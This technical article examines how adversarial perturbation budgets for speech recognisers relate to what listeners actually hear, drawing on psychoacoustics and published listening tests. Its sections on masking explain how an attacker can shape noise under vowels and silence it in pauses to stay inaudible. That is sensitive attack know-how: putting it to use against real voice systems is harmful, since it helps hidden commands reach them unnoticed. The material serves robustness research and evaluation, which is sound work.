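With dB_x(δ) = −31 dB, this recording and this perturbation have an SNR of 31 − 20 + 0 = 11 dB. The speech then has about 13 times the average power of the perturbation, while the quiet-room comparison suggests a factor of more than 1,000. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were probably less dense than this one, at least where the attack penalised their energy, so 11 dB is the worst case for such a recording, not an estimate of their results. However, the peak ratio alone can't rule out an SNR that low.

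They also plotted 500 samples of an original waveform with its −30 dB adversarial version on top and found the two nearly indistinguishable by eye, as expected when the deviation is at most 3% of the speech's peak. This visual similarity has little bearing on whether a listener would hear the difference, which also depends on frequency and on the other sounds present at that moment.

### One recording, three answers

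*On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) adds a measure that replaces each peak with the mean of the absolute sample values. This mean-amplitude ratio is 20·log10(mean|δᵢ|/mean|xᵢ|).

A simple one-second recording shows how much the measures can differ. For a tenth of a second, the samples are at +0.5 or −0.5 to represent a short word, and the rest is digital silence. The first perturbation is at ±0.005 throughout, and the second is a single sample of 0.005. The table lists the SNR with its sign reversed, so that more negative means quieter in every column.

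| Perturbation | Peak ratio, dB_x(δ) | SNR, sign reversed | Mean-amplitude ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.005 at every sample | −40 dB | −30 dB | −20 dB |
| One sample at 0.005 | −40 dB | −72 dB | −104 dB |

For the first perturbation, the 10 dB steps come from the silence, which doesn't affect the peak ratio. Including the silence divides the average power of the speech by ten, which is 10 dB, and divides the mean amplitude by ten, which is 20 dB. The perturbation has no silent part, so its averages don't fall. For the second perturbation, the order reverses because the click's brevity lowers its averages but not its peak.

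The same disagreement appears in real recordings. Vadillo and Santana made universal perturbations for one-second voice commands, each meant for recordings of a single command. By the peak ratio, the mean distortion was below −40 dB for every class except background noise, which averaged −29.5 dB. Vadillo and Santana attributed the exception to those recordings being quieter. In each of the other classes, the distortion was below −32 dB, the level earlier papers had treated as acceptable, in about 89% or more of the recordings.

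They then divided each recording into a vocal part (the continuous stretch holding about 95% of the energy) and a background part (everything before and after it). In the vocal part, nearly all the recordings were well below −32 dB on both measures. In the background part, the distortion was acceptable by the peak ratio, but by mean amplitude the great majority of recordings exceeded −32 dB, and about half exceeded −20 dB. This is probably because the background part includes the faint beginning and end of the word, which can set its peak without raising its average much. A researcher who reported only the peak ratio would have accepted perturbations averaging a tenth or more of the background's amplitude.

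### When the unit is missing

These conversions require knowing which scale ε is on. A budget of 0.2 is −14 dBFS on the floating-point scale and −104 dBFS on the integer scale.

In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library of ready-made attacks and defences, `eps` is on the same scale as the input, which the user chooses. The documentation for the fast gradient method lists a default of 0.3 without a unit, because the library also handles images and other data.

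One of ART's example notebooks uses projected gradient descent to attack a classifier of spoken digits. The classifier misclassifies a "1" as a "9" with ε = 0.2, and a "5" as a "6" and an "8" as a "3" with ε = 0.5. According to the notebook, there is "almost no hearable difference" between the original and the attacked audio. A reader who took 0.2 as a fraction of full scale would conclude that a perturbation allowed to peak as high as −14 dBFS was almost inaudible.

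The notebook's code points to the other reading. It sets the valid range to that of 16-bit integers, −2¹⁵ to 2¹⁵ − 1, but that alone doesn't prove that the samples use this range. The notebook requires version 0.4.0 of torchaudio, PyTorch's audio library, and loads the samples with its `load_wav` function. According to PyTorch's *torchaudio.backend*, the older form of this function shifts its input right by 16 bits. The underlying reader supplies 32-bit integers, so the shift divides them by 65,536 and leaves values on the 16-bit scale. The notebook then resamples the audio from 48 kHz to 8 kHz without rescaling it.

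So ε = 0.2 here means a fifth of one integer step, and ε = 0.5 means half a step, or −96 dBFS. For speech with an RMS level of 0.05, ε = 0.2 guarantees an SNR of at least 78 dB, which makes the claim about audibility easy to believe. The notebook mainly shows how fragile this classifier is. It provides no evidence about budgets of 0.2 on the floating-point scale.

Saving the file as 16-bit audio may change such a small perturbation. The resampled values are no longer whole numbers, so a change of 0.2 pushes roughly one sample in five across a rounding boundary. Rounding moves those samples by a whole step and leaves the others as they would have been without the attack. The saved perturbation would then have a peak five times the stated budget.

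The software version matters just as much. From version 0.8.0, torchaudio's default on Linux and macOS is a newer reader whose `load_wav` function, like `load`, returns values between −1 and 1. The line `epsilon = .2` would then permit a peak of −14 dBFS, 90 dB higher than before, and the guaranteed SNR for the same speech would fall from 78 dB to −12 dB. The valid range of ±2¹⁵ would have no effect, because no sample would come near its limits. The pretrained classifier would also receive inputs 32,768 times smaller than those it was trained on, which might change the attack's results.

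The term "normalised audio" is ambiguous. In PyTorch's *torchaudio.load*, the `normalize` argument converts integer samples to floating point without changing the volume, whereas peak normalisation does change it. For speech that peaks at 0.25, a budget of 0.02 is −22 dB relative to the speech's peak after the type conversion but −34 dB after peak normalisation. Both versions have a full scale of 1.0, so readers need the peak or RMS level of the speech given to the attack to tell them apart.

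## Why the same ε can be inaudible or obvious

Whether a listener hears a perturbation depends on its frequencies, its duration and the other sounds present at the time. A budget ε fixes none of these. Experiments on hearing (psychoacoustics) have measured how much each one matters.

### The threshold in quiet

The threshold in quiet is the lowest level at which a person can detect a sound when nothing else is playing. It varies enormously with frequency. The International Organization for Standardization publishes reference values in ISO's *Acoustics — Normal equal-loudness-level contours* (2023):

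| Frequency of a steady pure tone | Threshold in quiet |
|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 78.1 dB SPL |
| 50 Hz | 44.0 dB SPL |
| 125 Hz | 22.1 dB SPL |
| 500 Hz | 4.4 dB SPL |
| 1,000 Hz | 2.4 dB SPL |
| 3,150 Hz | −6.0 dB SPL |
| 4,000 Hz | −5.4 dB SPL |
| 8,000 Hz | 12.6 dB SPL |

The ear is most sensitive at around 3,150 Hz, where the hearing threshold is 50 dB lower than at 50 Hz. A tone at 50 Hz therefore needs about 316 times the amplitude of one at 3,150 Hz to be just audible. These figures have been stable, with the latest revision of the standard changing its values by at most 0.6 dB (Suzuki, Takeshima and Kurakata, 2024, *Revision of ISO 226 "Normal Equal-Loudness-Level Contours" from 2003 to 2023 edition*).

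The values are averages for people aged 18 to 25 with healthy hearing, who face the source and listen with both ears. ISO defines the threshold as the level at which a person detects the sound half the time. Some people can therefore hear a tone slightly below the published value. *On the potential sources of a low-frequency sound percept* reports that at 31.5 Hz, the most sensitive 1% of listeners have thresholds about 17 dB below the median.

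### Masking in frequency

Speech raises the level at which other sounds become audible. This happens because each frequency vibrates a membrane in the cochlea, the spiral organ in the inner ear, most strongly at a particular place. *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio* (Painter and Spanias, 2000), a review of audio compression, describes the cochlea as a bank of overlapping filters. The width of one filter, called a critical band, is about 100 Hz for frequencies up to 500 Hz and about 20% of the centre frequency above that.

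*Mechanisms of auditory masking in marine mammals* explains that, in the standard model of masking for mammals generally, only sound inside an auditory filter helps to hide a signal at that filter's centre frequency. A loud vowel with most of its energy below 1,000 Hz may therefore do little to hide a hiss at 5,000 Hz.

How much a sound hides also depends on whether it resembles a tone or noise. In Painter and Spanias's examples, a narrow band of noise at 80 dB SPL, centred on 410 Hz, just hides a 410 Hz tone at 76 dB, but a 1,000 Hz tone at 80 dB hides a band of noise around it only up to 56 dB. Across studies, noise has to be 21 to 28 dB weaker than a tone before the tone hides it. This makes a noisy perturbation harder to hide in speech, because the vowels that supply most of the power in speech consist largely of tone-like harmonics.

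A sound also masks some noise in neighbouring bands, more at higher frequencies than at lower ones. According to Painter and Spanias, audio coders often use slopes on which this effect falls by about 10 dB for each critical band above the masking sound and 25 dB for each band below it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the result with a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, which raises the hearing threshold at nearby frequencies but not at distant ones. If noise must be 24 dB below the tone to be hidden, such a tone would hide noise of up to 36 dB in its own band. Two bands higher, at roughly 1,400 Hz, the limit would be 16 dB. Two bands lower, it would be −14 dB, which is below the threshold in quiet, so the tone makes no difference there.

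### Masking in time, and how the ear sums energy

A loud sound also hides weaker sounds shortly before and after it. Painter and Spanias report that significant masking extends only 1 to 2 milliseconds before the loud sound begins, but 50 to 300 milliseconds after it ends, depending on the masker's strength and duration. Bidelman, Jennings and Strickland (2015), in *PsyAcoustX*, found the same asymmetry in one listener, using a 10-millisecond tone and a 50-millisecond burst of noise. An attacker can therefore hide a perturbation more easily in the tail of a word than in the silence before it, which is unmasked until just before the word begins.

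Short sounds mask what follows them for much less time than long sounds do. *Auditory Time-Frequency Masking for Spectrally and Temporally Maximally-Compact Stimuli* reports masking for no more than 20 milliseconds after its very brief maskers, but cites earlier experiments in which maskers of 100 to 500 milliseconds still had an effect 100 milliseconds or more after they ended. A long vowel should therefore hide a perturbation further into the following pause than the burst of a "t" does.

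The perturbation's duration also matters. Listeners accumulate evidence over time, so a brief sound has to be stronger than a long one to be detected. *Temporal integration of infrasound at threshold* (Friedrich, Joost and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier work on tones between 500 Hz and 4 kHz, in which the threshold falls by 2 to 3 dB each time the duration doubles. If the ear simply added up energy, the fall would be 3 dB. Some researchers think the threshold stops falling at about 200 milliseconds, though others disagree. At 2 to 3 dB per doubling, a 10-millisecond tone has to be 9 to 13 dB stronger than a 200-millisecond one.

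### Six sounds with the same peak

Comparing a perturbation with these thresholds requires converting its level in the file to a level in the air. Suppose the speech has an RMS level of 0.05, which is −26 dBFS, and the listener plays it at 65 dB SPL. Adding 91 dB to any RMS level in dBFS then gives the level in dB SPL. The speech level and the playback level are both assumptions, and 65 dB SPL is slightly louder than Hugging Face's figure for a normal speaking voice. The conversion also assumes that the equipment reproduces all frequencies equally well.

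Each perturbation in the table has a peak of exactly 0.002, so an L-infinity budget does not distinguish between them. The verdicts are estimates based on the thresholds above.

| Perturbation | Level at the listener | Level needed to hear it | Audible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset of 0.002 | 37 dB, nominally | More than 120 dB | No |
| 50 Hz hum | 34 dB | 44 dB | Not to most people |
| 3 kHz tone | 34 dB | About −6 dB in quiet | Plainly, in a pause |
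| One click | About 2 dB, averaged over 200 ms | About the same | Barely, if at all |
| Steady noise, ±0.002 at every sample | 37 dB | Far lower in quiet | Yes, as a hiss in pauses |
| Noise shaped to lie under the speech | 25 dB, during a vowel | 32 dB or more | No |

A constant offset raises every sample by the same amount. It has the largest RMS level that the budget allows, but it doesn't vibrate, so it has no pitch or loudness. Most playback equipment also blocks a constant voltage. The only risk is a faint click where the signal jumps abruptly by 0.002 at the ends of the recording, and a gradual fade would avoid it. Frequencies close to zero are almost as hard to hear as a constant offset. *Should Limit Values Be Set for Infrasound Caused by Wind Turbines?* gives average hearing thresholds of 88 dB at 16 Hz, 96 dB at 10 Hz and 124 dB at 2 Hz.

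The hum and the 3 kHz tone have the same peak, RMS level and SNR, but the hum is 10 dB below the average threshold and the tone is about 40 dB above it. In silence, an average young listener would hear the hum only if its peak rose to about 0.0063, and would stop hearing the tone only if its peak fell to 0.00002. During speech, a "sh" sound with 40 dB of noise in the tone's critical band would probably hide the tone, since noise can mask a tone that is only a few decibels weaker, but the tone would be audible again in the next pause.

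The click is a single sample at 0.002. If the ear adds up energy over 200 milliseconds, or 3,200 samples, the click is equivalent to a steady sound with an RMS level of 0.002/√3,200, or 0.000035, which is 2 dB SPL. The energy is spread over the whole range up to 8 kHz, so the critical band where hearing is best gets about −9 dB, slightly below the threshold of −6 dB. This assumes that the threshold falls by 3 dB each time the duration doubles. If it falls by only 2 dB, a click needs less energy to be heard, and this one might be just audible in a very quiet room.

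If each sample of the steady noise is +0.002 or −0.002 at random, its power is also spread evenly up to 8 kHz. The critical band around 3,150 Hz then receives about 8% of that power, or 26 dB SPL. Published thresholds apply to pure tones, and Painter and Spanias caution against applying them directly to more complex noise. Here the noise exceeds the pure-tone threshold by 32 dB, so the difference between tones and noise hardly matters.

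Even at a single moment, speech masks this noise at some frequencies but not at others. For example, a vowel might have a level of 60 dB SPL in the 100 Hz-wide band around 500 Hz but only 30 dB in the 1,000 Hz-wide band around 5 kHz. In the lower band, the noise is at 18 dB, 42 dB below the vowel, so the vowel masks it. In the upper band, the noise is at 28 dB, only 2 dB below the vowel, and is probably audible. The SNR for the whole recording, 28 dB, doesn't show this difference.

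Shaped noise avoids the problem by following the speech. An attacker could put all the noise into the band around 500 Hz during the vowel and stop it in pauses. Ordinary noise has occasional high peaks, so its RMS level is well below its peak. If the RMS level is a quarter of the peak, or 0.0005, the noise is at 25 dB SPL. Even on the strictest of the published figures, the vowel at 60 dB hides noise at up to 32 dB. That leaves a margin of 7 dB, so the attacker could more than double the perturbation's peak at that moment without making it audible.

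*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that places the perturbation where the speech would mask it, even if that makes it fairly strong in absolute terms. Qin and colleagues observe that an attack limited only by its peak amplitude tends to add a small perturbation consistently throughout the recording. The perturbation is therefore as strong in the pauses, where a listener is most likely to notice it, as in the vowels.

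### A small ε is not enough

Speech recordings are rarely silent between words. Suppose the background in a pause has an RMS level of 0.0005. Steady noise at ±0.002 has four times that amplitude, so it is 12 dB above the background. At the assumed volume, the background is 25 dB SPL and the perturbation is 37 dB SPL. A listener would hear hiss in the pause, although ε is only 0.2% of full scale and the SNR measured over the speech is 28 dB.

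Masking in time hides the noise only at the edges of the pause. In a half-second pause, the previous word hides it for at most 300 milliseconds and the next word for another 1 or 2. That leaves about 200 milliseconds of unmasked noise, long enough for the ear to accumulate most of the energy it can.

Turning the volume down does little to hide the perturbation, because the background gets quieter by the same amount. In the ear's most sensitive band, the perturbation is 32 dB above the threshold in quiet. A listener would have to play the speech at about 33 dB SPL to bring the perturbation below that threshold, and would then struggle to hear much of the speech.

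Painter and Spanias cite a study of the smallest detectable difference in the level of broadband noise, which implies that noise masks other noise 26 dB weaker. If the added noise is an exact in-phase copy of the masker, it raises the level by 0.4 dB. Unrelated noise produces the same rise when it is 10 dB weaker than the background. For the perturbation to be inaudible by this criterion, its RMS level can be no more than about 0.00016, which limits ε for steady noise to about five 16-bit steps. This assumes that the perturbation has the same spectrum as the background. Room noise is usually strongest at low frequencies, so a hiss spread evenly across frequencies would stand out more.

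Applying this limit throughout the recording would reduce the budget by 22 dB from 0.002, even in the vowels, where the speech could hide a much stronger perturbation. A single ε has to be strict enough for the quietest moment, or the perturbation may be audible there. Vadillo and Santana found the same problem in the background parts of their voice commands.

### A small ε is not necessary either

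Some changes exceed any reasonable budget but leave the recording sounding the same or almost the same. The next table lists three, for a recording that peaks at 0.5. The examples use a steady 500 Hz tone instead of speech to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Change | Perturbation, δᵢ | Peak of δ | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain raised by 0.5 dB | 0.059·xᵢ | 0.030 | 25 dB |
| Delay of one sample | xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ | 0.098 | 14 dB |
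| Reversed polarity | −2xᵢ | 1.0 | −6 dB |

Raising the gain by 0.5 dB multiplies every sample by 1.059. The peak of δ is then about 15 times a budget of 0.002, but the result is the same voice, very slightly louder. The change can sometimes be detected, since it is slightly larger than the 0.4 dB step that attentive listeners can just detect in steady broadband noise. But the level of speech varies by many times that amount from one syllable to the next, so few people would notice the change, and no one would hear it as added noise.

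A delay of one sample at 16 kHz lasts 0.0625 milliseconds. If it applies equally to both ears, it is like moving the loudspeaker back about 2 centimetres. The resulting δ is nevertheless almost 50 times the budget, and it grows with frequency. At 4,000 Hz, its amplitude is 1.4 times that of the tone. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2025) make the related objection to mean squared error that delaying audio by a few milliseconds can produce a very large error with almost no loss of intelligibility.

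Reversing the polarity flips the sign of every sample, as swapping the two wires of a loudspeaker would. The strength of each frequency and the rhythm of the speech stay the same. Because speech waveforms are somewhat lopsided, a careful listener might hear a slight difference in a direct comparison, but most would not. Yet the perturbation is twice the size of the speech and 500 times the budget.

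These changes are of little use to an attacker. Reversing polarity, for example, leaves the energies that Whisper computes in each frequency band unchanged. But the changes show why measuring δ on its own can mislead. The listener hears only the sum x + δ, and in all three cases δ is so closely related to x that the sum sounds nearly the same as x. An SNR limit fails here too, and so would a masking threshold that treats δ as a separate sound, because a perturbation twice as strong as the speech in every band is far above any such threshold.

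### The ε that would guarantee inaudibility

An ε small enough to keep every possible perturbation below the threshold of hearing in quiet would guarantee inaudibility. If speech at −26 dBFS is played at 65 dB SPL, then 0 dB SPL corresponds to −91 dBFS, an amplitude of about 0.00003, or roughly one 16-bit step. The RMS level of δ can't exceed ε, so if ε is set to that amplitude, no perturbation can exceed 0 dB SPL.

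Designers of audio compression conventionally use nearly the same figure. Painter and Spanias explain that designers often set the lowest point of the threshold curve equal to the energy of one bit of amplitude, which amounts to assuming that the smallest possible signal plays at near 0 dB SPL. They call this assumption conservative for quiet to moderate listening in ordinary surroundings.

Zero dB SPL isn't quite low enough for the worst case, because the average young listener can hear a 4,000 Hz tone at −5.4 dB SPL. The repeating pattern +ε, +ε, −ε, −ε from the resampling example is exactly such a tone, and its RMS level is ε. Keeping it below the threshold requires an ε of −96.4 dBFS, or about 0.000015. (Hearing is 0.6 dB more sensitive at 3,150 Hz, but a perturbation limited to ±ε can't concentrate quite as much power there.)

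That is half of one 16-bit step. Any change to a sample in a 16-bit file is at least a whole step, so at this volume only an unchanged file is sure to meet the limit. The limit still isn't safe for everyone, because half of listeners have better hearing than the median. If the most sensitive listeners could hear sounds 17 dB quieter than the median listener can at 4,000 Hz, as they can at 31.5 Hz, ε would have to fall to about 0.000002.

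The result changes in direct proportion to the volume setting. The loudest setting in the next table follows the film industry's convention, which would put this speech at about 80 dB SPL.

| Speech level at the listener | ε for 0 dB SPL | ε for the 4,000 Hz threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 55 dB SPL | 0.00009 (2.9 steps) | 0.00005 (1.6 steps) |
| 65 dB SPL | 0.00003 (0.9 steps) | 0.000015 (0.5 steps) |
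| 80 dB SPL | 0.000005 (0.16 steps) | 0.000003 (0.09 steps) |

Researchers have to measure a real set-up to know which row applies to it. Bidelman and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to play a 1,000 Hz tone of known digital amplitude and read the sound pressure from a meter. Researchers who send audio files to volunteers at home can't do this, and each volunteer's set-up may match a different row.

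Noise can mask a perturbation, which allows a larger ε. Suppose the room contributes 10 dB SPL of noise in the critical band around 4,000 Hz. In the experiments that Painter and Spanias cite, listeners could detect a tone in noise once its level reached a threshold between 5 dB below and 5 dB above that of the noise. At the lower threshold, the tone stays inaudible up to 5 dB SPL, so ε can rise to 0.00005, or about 1.6 steps. Each further 10 dB of room noise multiplies the allowed ε by about three. But the listener can undo this by turning up the volume, which makes the perturbation louder without affecting the room noise. Background noise in the recording gets louder along with the perturbation, so its masking effect doesn't depend on the volume.

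A budget of 0.002 is 42 dB above the silent-room limit. Room noise alone would hide the most audible perturbation within that budget only if the band around 4,000 Hz contained about 42 dB SPL of noise, which would probably mask some of the weaker consonants too.

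## What listeners hear in tests

Research groups have asked listeners different questions about adversarial recordings, so their results can look contradictory. In one test, every listener confirmed the words of recordings with budgets of 0.2 or more. In another, listeners almost always noticed perturbations with an RMS level below 0.001, except in the loudest recordings. The first result shows only that the speech was still intelligible, because people can follow a sentence through noise that they plainly hear.

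### What each question can show

| Question | What the answer can show |
|---|---|
| Is X the same as A or as B? (ABX test) | Whether the listener can tell the two versions apart |
| Are these two recordings identical? | Whether the listener notices a difference and is sure enough to report it |
| Which of these two is the original? | Whether the listener notices a difference and knows which version has the perturbation |
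| Is there any noise in this recording? | Whether something seems out of place when there is no original to compare |
| Does this recording sound artificial? | Whether the listener takes the perturbation for ordinary background noise |
| Which words did you hear? | Whether the speech is still intelligible |

The questions are ordered roughly from most to least sensitive. In an ABX test, the listener hears the original and the attacked recording as A and B, in either order, then hears one of them again as X and says which it was. Guessing gives 50% correct answers. The listener doesn't have to describe the difference or know which version is the original, so even a faint difference can raise the score.

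Every question needs a control, because people also report noise in unaltered recordings and differences between identical ones. A simple way to correct for this is to assume that listeners hear the perturbation in a fraction d of cases and otherwise answer as they would without it. If they say "noisy" for a fraction g of unaltered recordings and a fraction p of attacked ones, then p = d + (1 − d)·g, so d = (p − g)/(1 − g). This is crude, because hearing isn't all or nothing, but it puts answers to different questions on a common scale.

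### Amplitude-bounded and masked examples side by side

Qin and colleagues asked listeners three of these questions. They made two adversarial versions of each of 100 audiobook recordings, both with the same target sentence. One version used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which bounds the perturbation's peak, and the other used Qin and colleagues' own attack, which relies on masking and sets no limit on the final peak. Both attacks succeeded on every recording.

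Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person made 20 comparisons in one of three experiments and could replay the clips. The researchers then removed three people who had failed questions with obvious answers.

| Answer | Control | Amplitude-bounded | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This recording has background noise" | 19% (clean audio) | 66% | 23% |
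| Chose the original as the more natural of two | 50% (guessing) | 82% | 66% |
| "These two recordings are identical" | 85% (true duplicates) | 24% | 76% |

After correction for guessing, listeners heard the amplitude-bounded perturbations in 58% of cases on the noise question, 64% when choosing the original and 72% when judging whether two recordings were identical. Carlini and Wagner's attack shrinks the bound ε separately for each recording, so these percentages are averages over a range of peak amplitudes.

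For the masked examples, the corrected figures are 5%, 32% and 11%. The difference between 32% and 11% probably arises because listeners were asked different questions. A listener with a faint suspicion can call two recordings identical, but someone who has to choose between them will act on the suspicion and often be right. Listeners preferred the masked example to the amplitude-bounded one 83% of the time, about as often as they preferred the original to the amplitude-bounded one.

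Qin and colleagues call the noise question the most representative of a real attack, in which the victim has no original for comparison. They found no statistically significant difference between masked examples and clean audio on that question, but the test could have missed a modest difference. If the remaining 77 people were split evenly among the experiments, and the clips evenly among the three conditions, each percentage is based on about 170 answers. The standard error of the 4-point difference is then a little over 4 points, so the true difference could be as large as 13 points. Answers from the same person also tend to be alike, which adds to the uncertainty.

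The paper defines an imperceptible example as one that people can't tell from the original. The masked examples came much closer to meeting this definition than the amplitude-bounded ones, but listeners still picked out the original two-thirds of the time.

Perturbations built to survive playback in a room were much easier to hear. Qin and colleagues first found a bound at which the attack worked in one simulated room, then raised the bound by 300 so that the attack would work in many. If the unit is one 16-bit step, as in Carlini and Wagner's work, the final bound was above 0.009 of full scale. Listeners called 100% of these examples noisy, identified the original 97% of the time and judged the two versions different 95% of the time. Adding the masking constraint lowered these figures to 83%, 89% and 71%, still well above the controls.

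### Less noticeable with more power

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, asked 25 friends and colleagues similar questions. Their baseline was Carlini and Wagner's attack with a penalty on the L2 norm, so the results are only indirect evidence about peak limits. Their psychoacoustic attack instead penalized perturbations that exceeded a masking threshold.

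| | Original | L2 baseline | Psychoacoustic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated clean | 82% | 14% | 36% |
| Judged identical to the original | 90% | 0% | 44% |
| Listener identified the original | – | 80% | 80% |
| Average SNR of the attack's examples | – | 22.7 dB | 7.1 dB |

Relative to the speech, the psychoacoustic perturbations had about 37 times the power of the baseline ones, yet listeners rated them clean more than twice as often. When listeners ranked four attacked versions of a recording by quality, with 1 as the best, the psychoacoustic version had an average rank of 1.18 and the baseline 2.58. The power comparison uses SNRs averaged over all the examples each attack produced, not just the few in the listening test, but a gap of almost 16 dB is unlikely to have reversed in those few.

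The baseline results also show a weakness in asking listeners to identify the original. No one judged a baseline example identical to its original, but a fifth of the answers named the wrong recording as the original. Listeners can hear that two recordings differ and still mistake the perturbation for part of the original sound. A score of 80% on this question can understate how often they noticed the perturbation, a problem that an ABX test avoids.

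Ettenhofer and colleagues' listeners judged masked examples identical to the originals 44% of the time, compared with 76% for Qin and colleagues' listeners. The two research teams attacked different recognisers with different masking models, so differences in the perturbations may explain the gap. Ettenhofer and colleagues' survey also displayed a small picture of each waveform, which may have given listeners clues. It used only two clips per attack for each of these questions, or 50 answers for each percentage, so one unusually noisy clip could change a result by many percentage points.

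Adding robustness to room echoes made the perturbations easier to hear, as it had for Qin and colleagues. When the attack used both the psychoacoustic penalty and simulated rooms, listeners rated only 6% of the examples clean and none identical to the original.

### The same perturbation in quiet and loud recordings

Vadillo and Santana also tested whether people could hear the perturbations in their voice commands. Most of these perturbations met the customary limit of −32 dB on the relative peak level, dB_x(δ). They gave 18 people six ABX trials each. Six people heard quiet recordings, six heard recordings of medium loudness and six heard loud ones.

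| Recordings | Correct ABX answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 35 of 36 (97.2%) | 85–99% |
| Medium | 33 of 36 (91.7%) | 78–98% |
| Loud | 20 of 36 (55.6%) | 38–72% |

Listeners in the quiet and medium groups detected the perturbation almost every time and were highly confident in more than three quarters of their answers. Listeners in the loud group did little better than chance and reported low confidence in 75% of their answers. The perturbations were well within the customary limit, so staying within it evidently doesn't make them inaudible.

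The perturbations were also weak in absolute terms. Vadillo and Santana limited the L2 norm to 0.1, which makes sense only on the floating-point scale. For a one-second clip of 16,000 samples, that limits the RMS level to 0.0008, or −62 dBFS. A peak budget of 0.002 would allow about six times that power.

How far the perturbation sits below the speech depends greatly on how loud the recording is. Vadillo and Santana grouped the recordings by mean absolute amplitude, with boundaries at 50 and 70 dB on a scale that appears to put 16-bit full scale at about 90 dB. If so, the loud recordings had a mean amplitude above a tenth of full scale, at least 42 dB above the perturbation's. The quiet recordings had a mean amplitude below a hundredth of full scale, which may have been only about 20 dB above the perturbation's.

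Their separate measurements of the speech and the background suggest that listeners heard the perturbation mainly before and after the word, where there was little sound to cover it. An ABX listener needs only one audible stretch to answer correctly, such as a hiss just before the word. Loud recordings often have louder backgrounds, which may have hidden the perturbation in those recordings.

Thirty-six trials are too few to establish Vadillo and Santana's conclusion that listeners couldn't distinguish the loud examples from the clean audio. Listeners needed 24 correct answers to beat guessing at the usual 5% significance level. If they had heard the perturbation in one trial in five and guessed in the rest, they would have been right 60% of the time on average, and a test of this size would have failed to detect that difference from guessing about three times in four. The upper end of the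 confidence interval, 72% correct, corresponds to hearing the perturbation in 44% of trials and guessing in the rest.

The same listeners also rated single clips for naturalness on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a clearly artificial sound or noise and 4 meant that any noise probably came from the microphone or the surroundings. They gave a 4 or 5 to 65.5% of clean clips and 33% of adversarial ones. The difference was largest for quiet recordings, where 86.9% of adversarial clips scored 1 or 2, compared with 14.7% of clean ones. For loud recordings, adversarial clips received a 4 or 5 slightly more often than clean clips. The clean and adversarial sets contained different mixes of commands, so some of the overall difference may come from the recordings, though the gap for quiet recordings would be hard to explain that way.

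The listening test used only universal perturbations. Vadillo and Santana had first tried perturbations fitted to individual recordings, but judged them "undoubtedly imperceptible" and so moved on to universal ones, which need more distortion. Their results therefore show that perturbations can be audible at accepted distortion levels, but not that all of them are.

### Noise ratings at three budgets

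Of these tests, the one by Chen and colleagues comes closest to varying ε. In their study of attacks on speaker recognition, 108 people on Mechanical Turk heard one recording at a time and labelled it "clean", "noisy" or "not sure". The set included 12 originals, 12 adversarial recordings with ε = 0.002 and three with ε = 0.1.

In *SirenAttack*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) asked 200 native English speakers whether one-word commands sounded abnormal. They limited the perturbation to 800, or 0.024 of full scale if the unit is a 16-bit step. Listeners could answer "no", "not sure", "a little noisy" or "noisy", and the paper's table combines the last two.

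| Study | ε | Heard noise in attacked audio | Heard noise in unaltered audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.002 | 20.2% | 10.7% |
| Du and colleagues | 0.024 | 49.0% | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.1 | 84.8% | 10.7% |

Reports of noise rise with the budget, but the three figures can't be treated as points on one curve, because Du and colleagues used different recordings and a different attack. Without a figure for unaltered clips, the share of their 49% caused by the perturbation is also unknown. If their listeners called a fifth of the unaltered clips noisy, correcting for guessing would lower 49% to 36%.

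Even within Chen and colleagues' study, other things changed along with ε. At the larger budget, they also required the speaker recogniser to accept the false identity with high confidence, which calls for a stronger perturbation. The three recordings they selected at that budget still worked after playback through a loudspeaker, whereas the 12 at the smaller budget did not. The two sets were also made from recordings of different utterances, some of which may have been noisier or cleaner to begin with. But a budget 50 times larger allows a perturbation up to 34 dB stronger, which is probably the main reason listeners noticed it so much more often.

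After correction for guessing, listeners appear to have heard the perturbation in about 11% of cases at ε = 0.002. By the psychoacoustic figures, steady noise at that amplitude should be audible as a hiss in quiet pauses. These findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues' listeners had no original for comparison, and hiss is common in recordings of speech. The recordings may also have had enough background noise to cover much of the perturbation. An ABX test of the same recordings might well have given a much higher figure.

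Du and colleagues also asked participants where any noise came from. Although 49% heard noise in the adversarial clips, only 7% attributed it to the clip itself. The rest blamed the loudspeaker or other equipment, or chose "other". Du and colleagues' conclusion that the attack is stealthy is reasonable if stealth means avoiding suspicion, but participants who blamed the loudspeaker still heard the noise.

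The paper cites a music-industry rule that noise is imperceptible only if the SNR is at least 20 dB, but argues that an attack need not meet it as long as people still perceive the audio correctly. Its adversarial examples against the classifier covered by the listening test had an average SNR of 22.4 dB, above that minimum. Half the participants still heard noise, but the test had no control, so this is weak evidence against the rule.

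To isolate the effect of ε, researchers would have to attack the same recordings at several budgets, keep the other settings fixed and run ABX trials at a known volume. The recordings would also need to vary in background noise, since Vadillo and Santana's results ranged from near certainty to near chance depending on how loud the recording was.

### When listeners report words or voices

Listeners recognise the words in attacked speech about as well as in clean speech, even when they notice the perturbation. Vadillo and Santana's subjects misidentified 9 of 110 clean commands and 4 of 106 adversarial ones. In Du and colleagues' study, listeners identified 93.5% of legitimate commands and 92.0% of adversarial ones, and no one heard the word the attack made the classifier report.

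In Ettenhofer and colleagues' survey, listeners transcribed every version correctly, including versions that respondents overwhelmingly rated as noisy elsewhere in the survey. Each person transcribed only one version, so each attack had about five listeners. One listener heard the word "please" in a baseline example whose target was "Please open the door". Two others heard something like extra words in the examples that combined masking with robustness, but couldn't identify them.

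Attacks that hide spoken commands in songs give a similar result. According to Vadillo and Santana's review, almost no participants in two such studies heard speech in the altered songs, but a considerable share noticed an abnormal noise.

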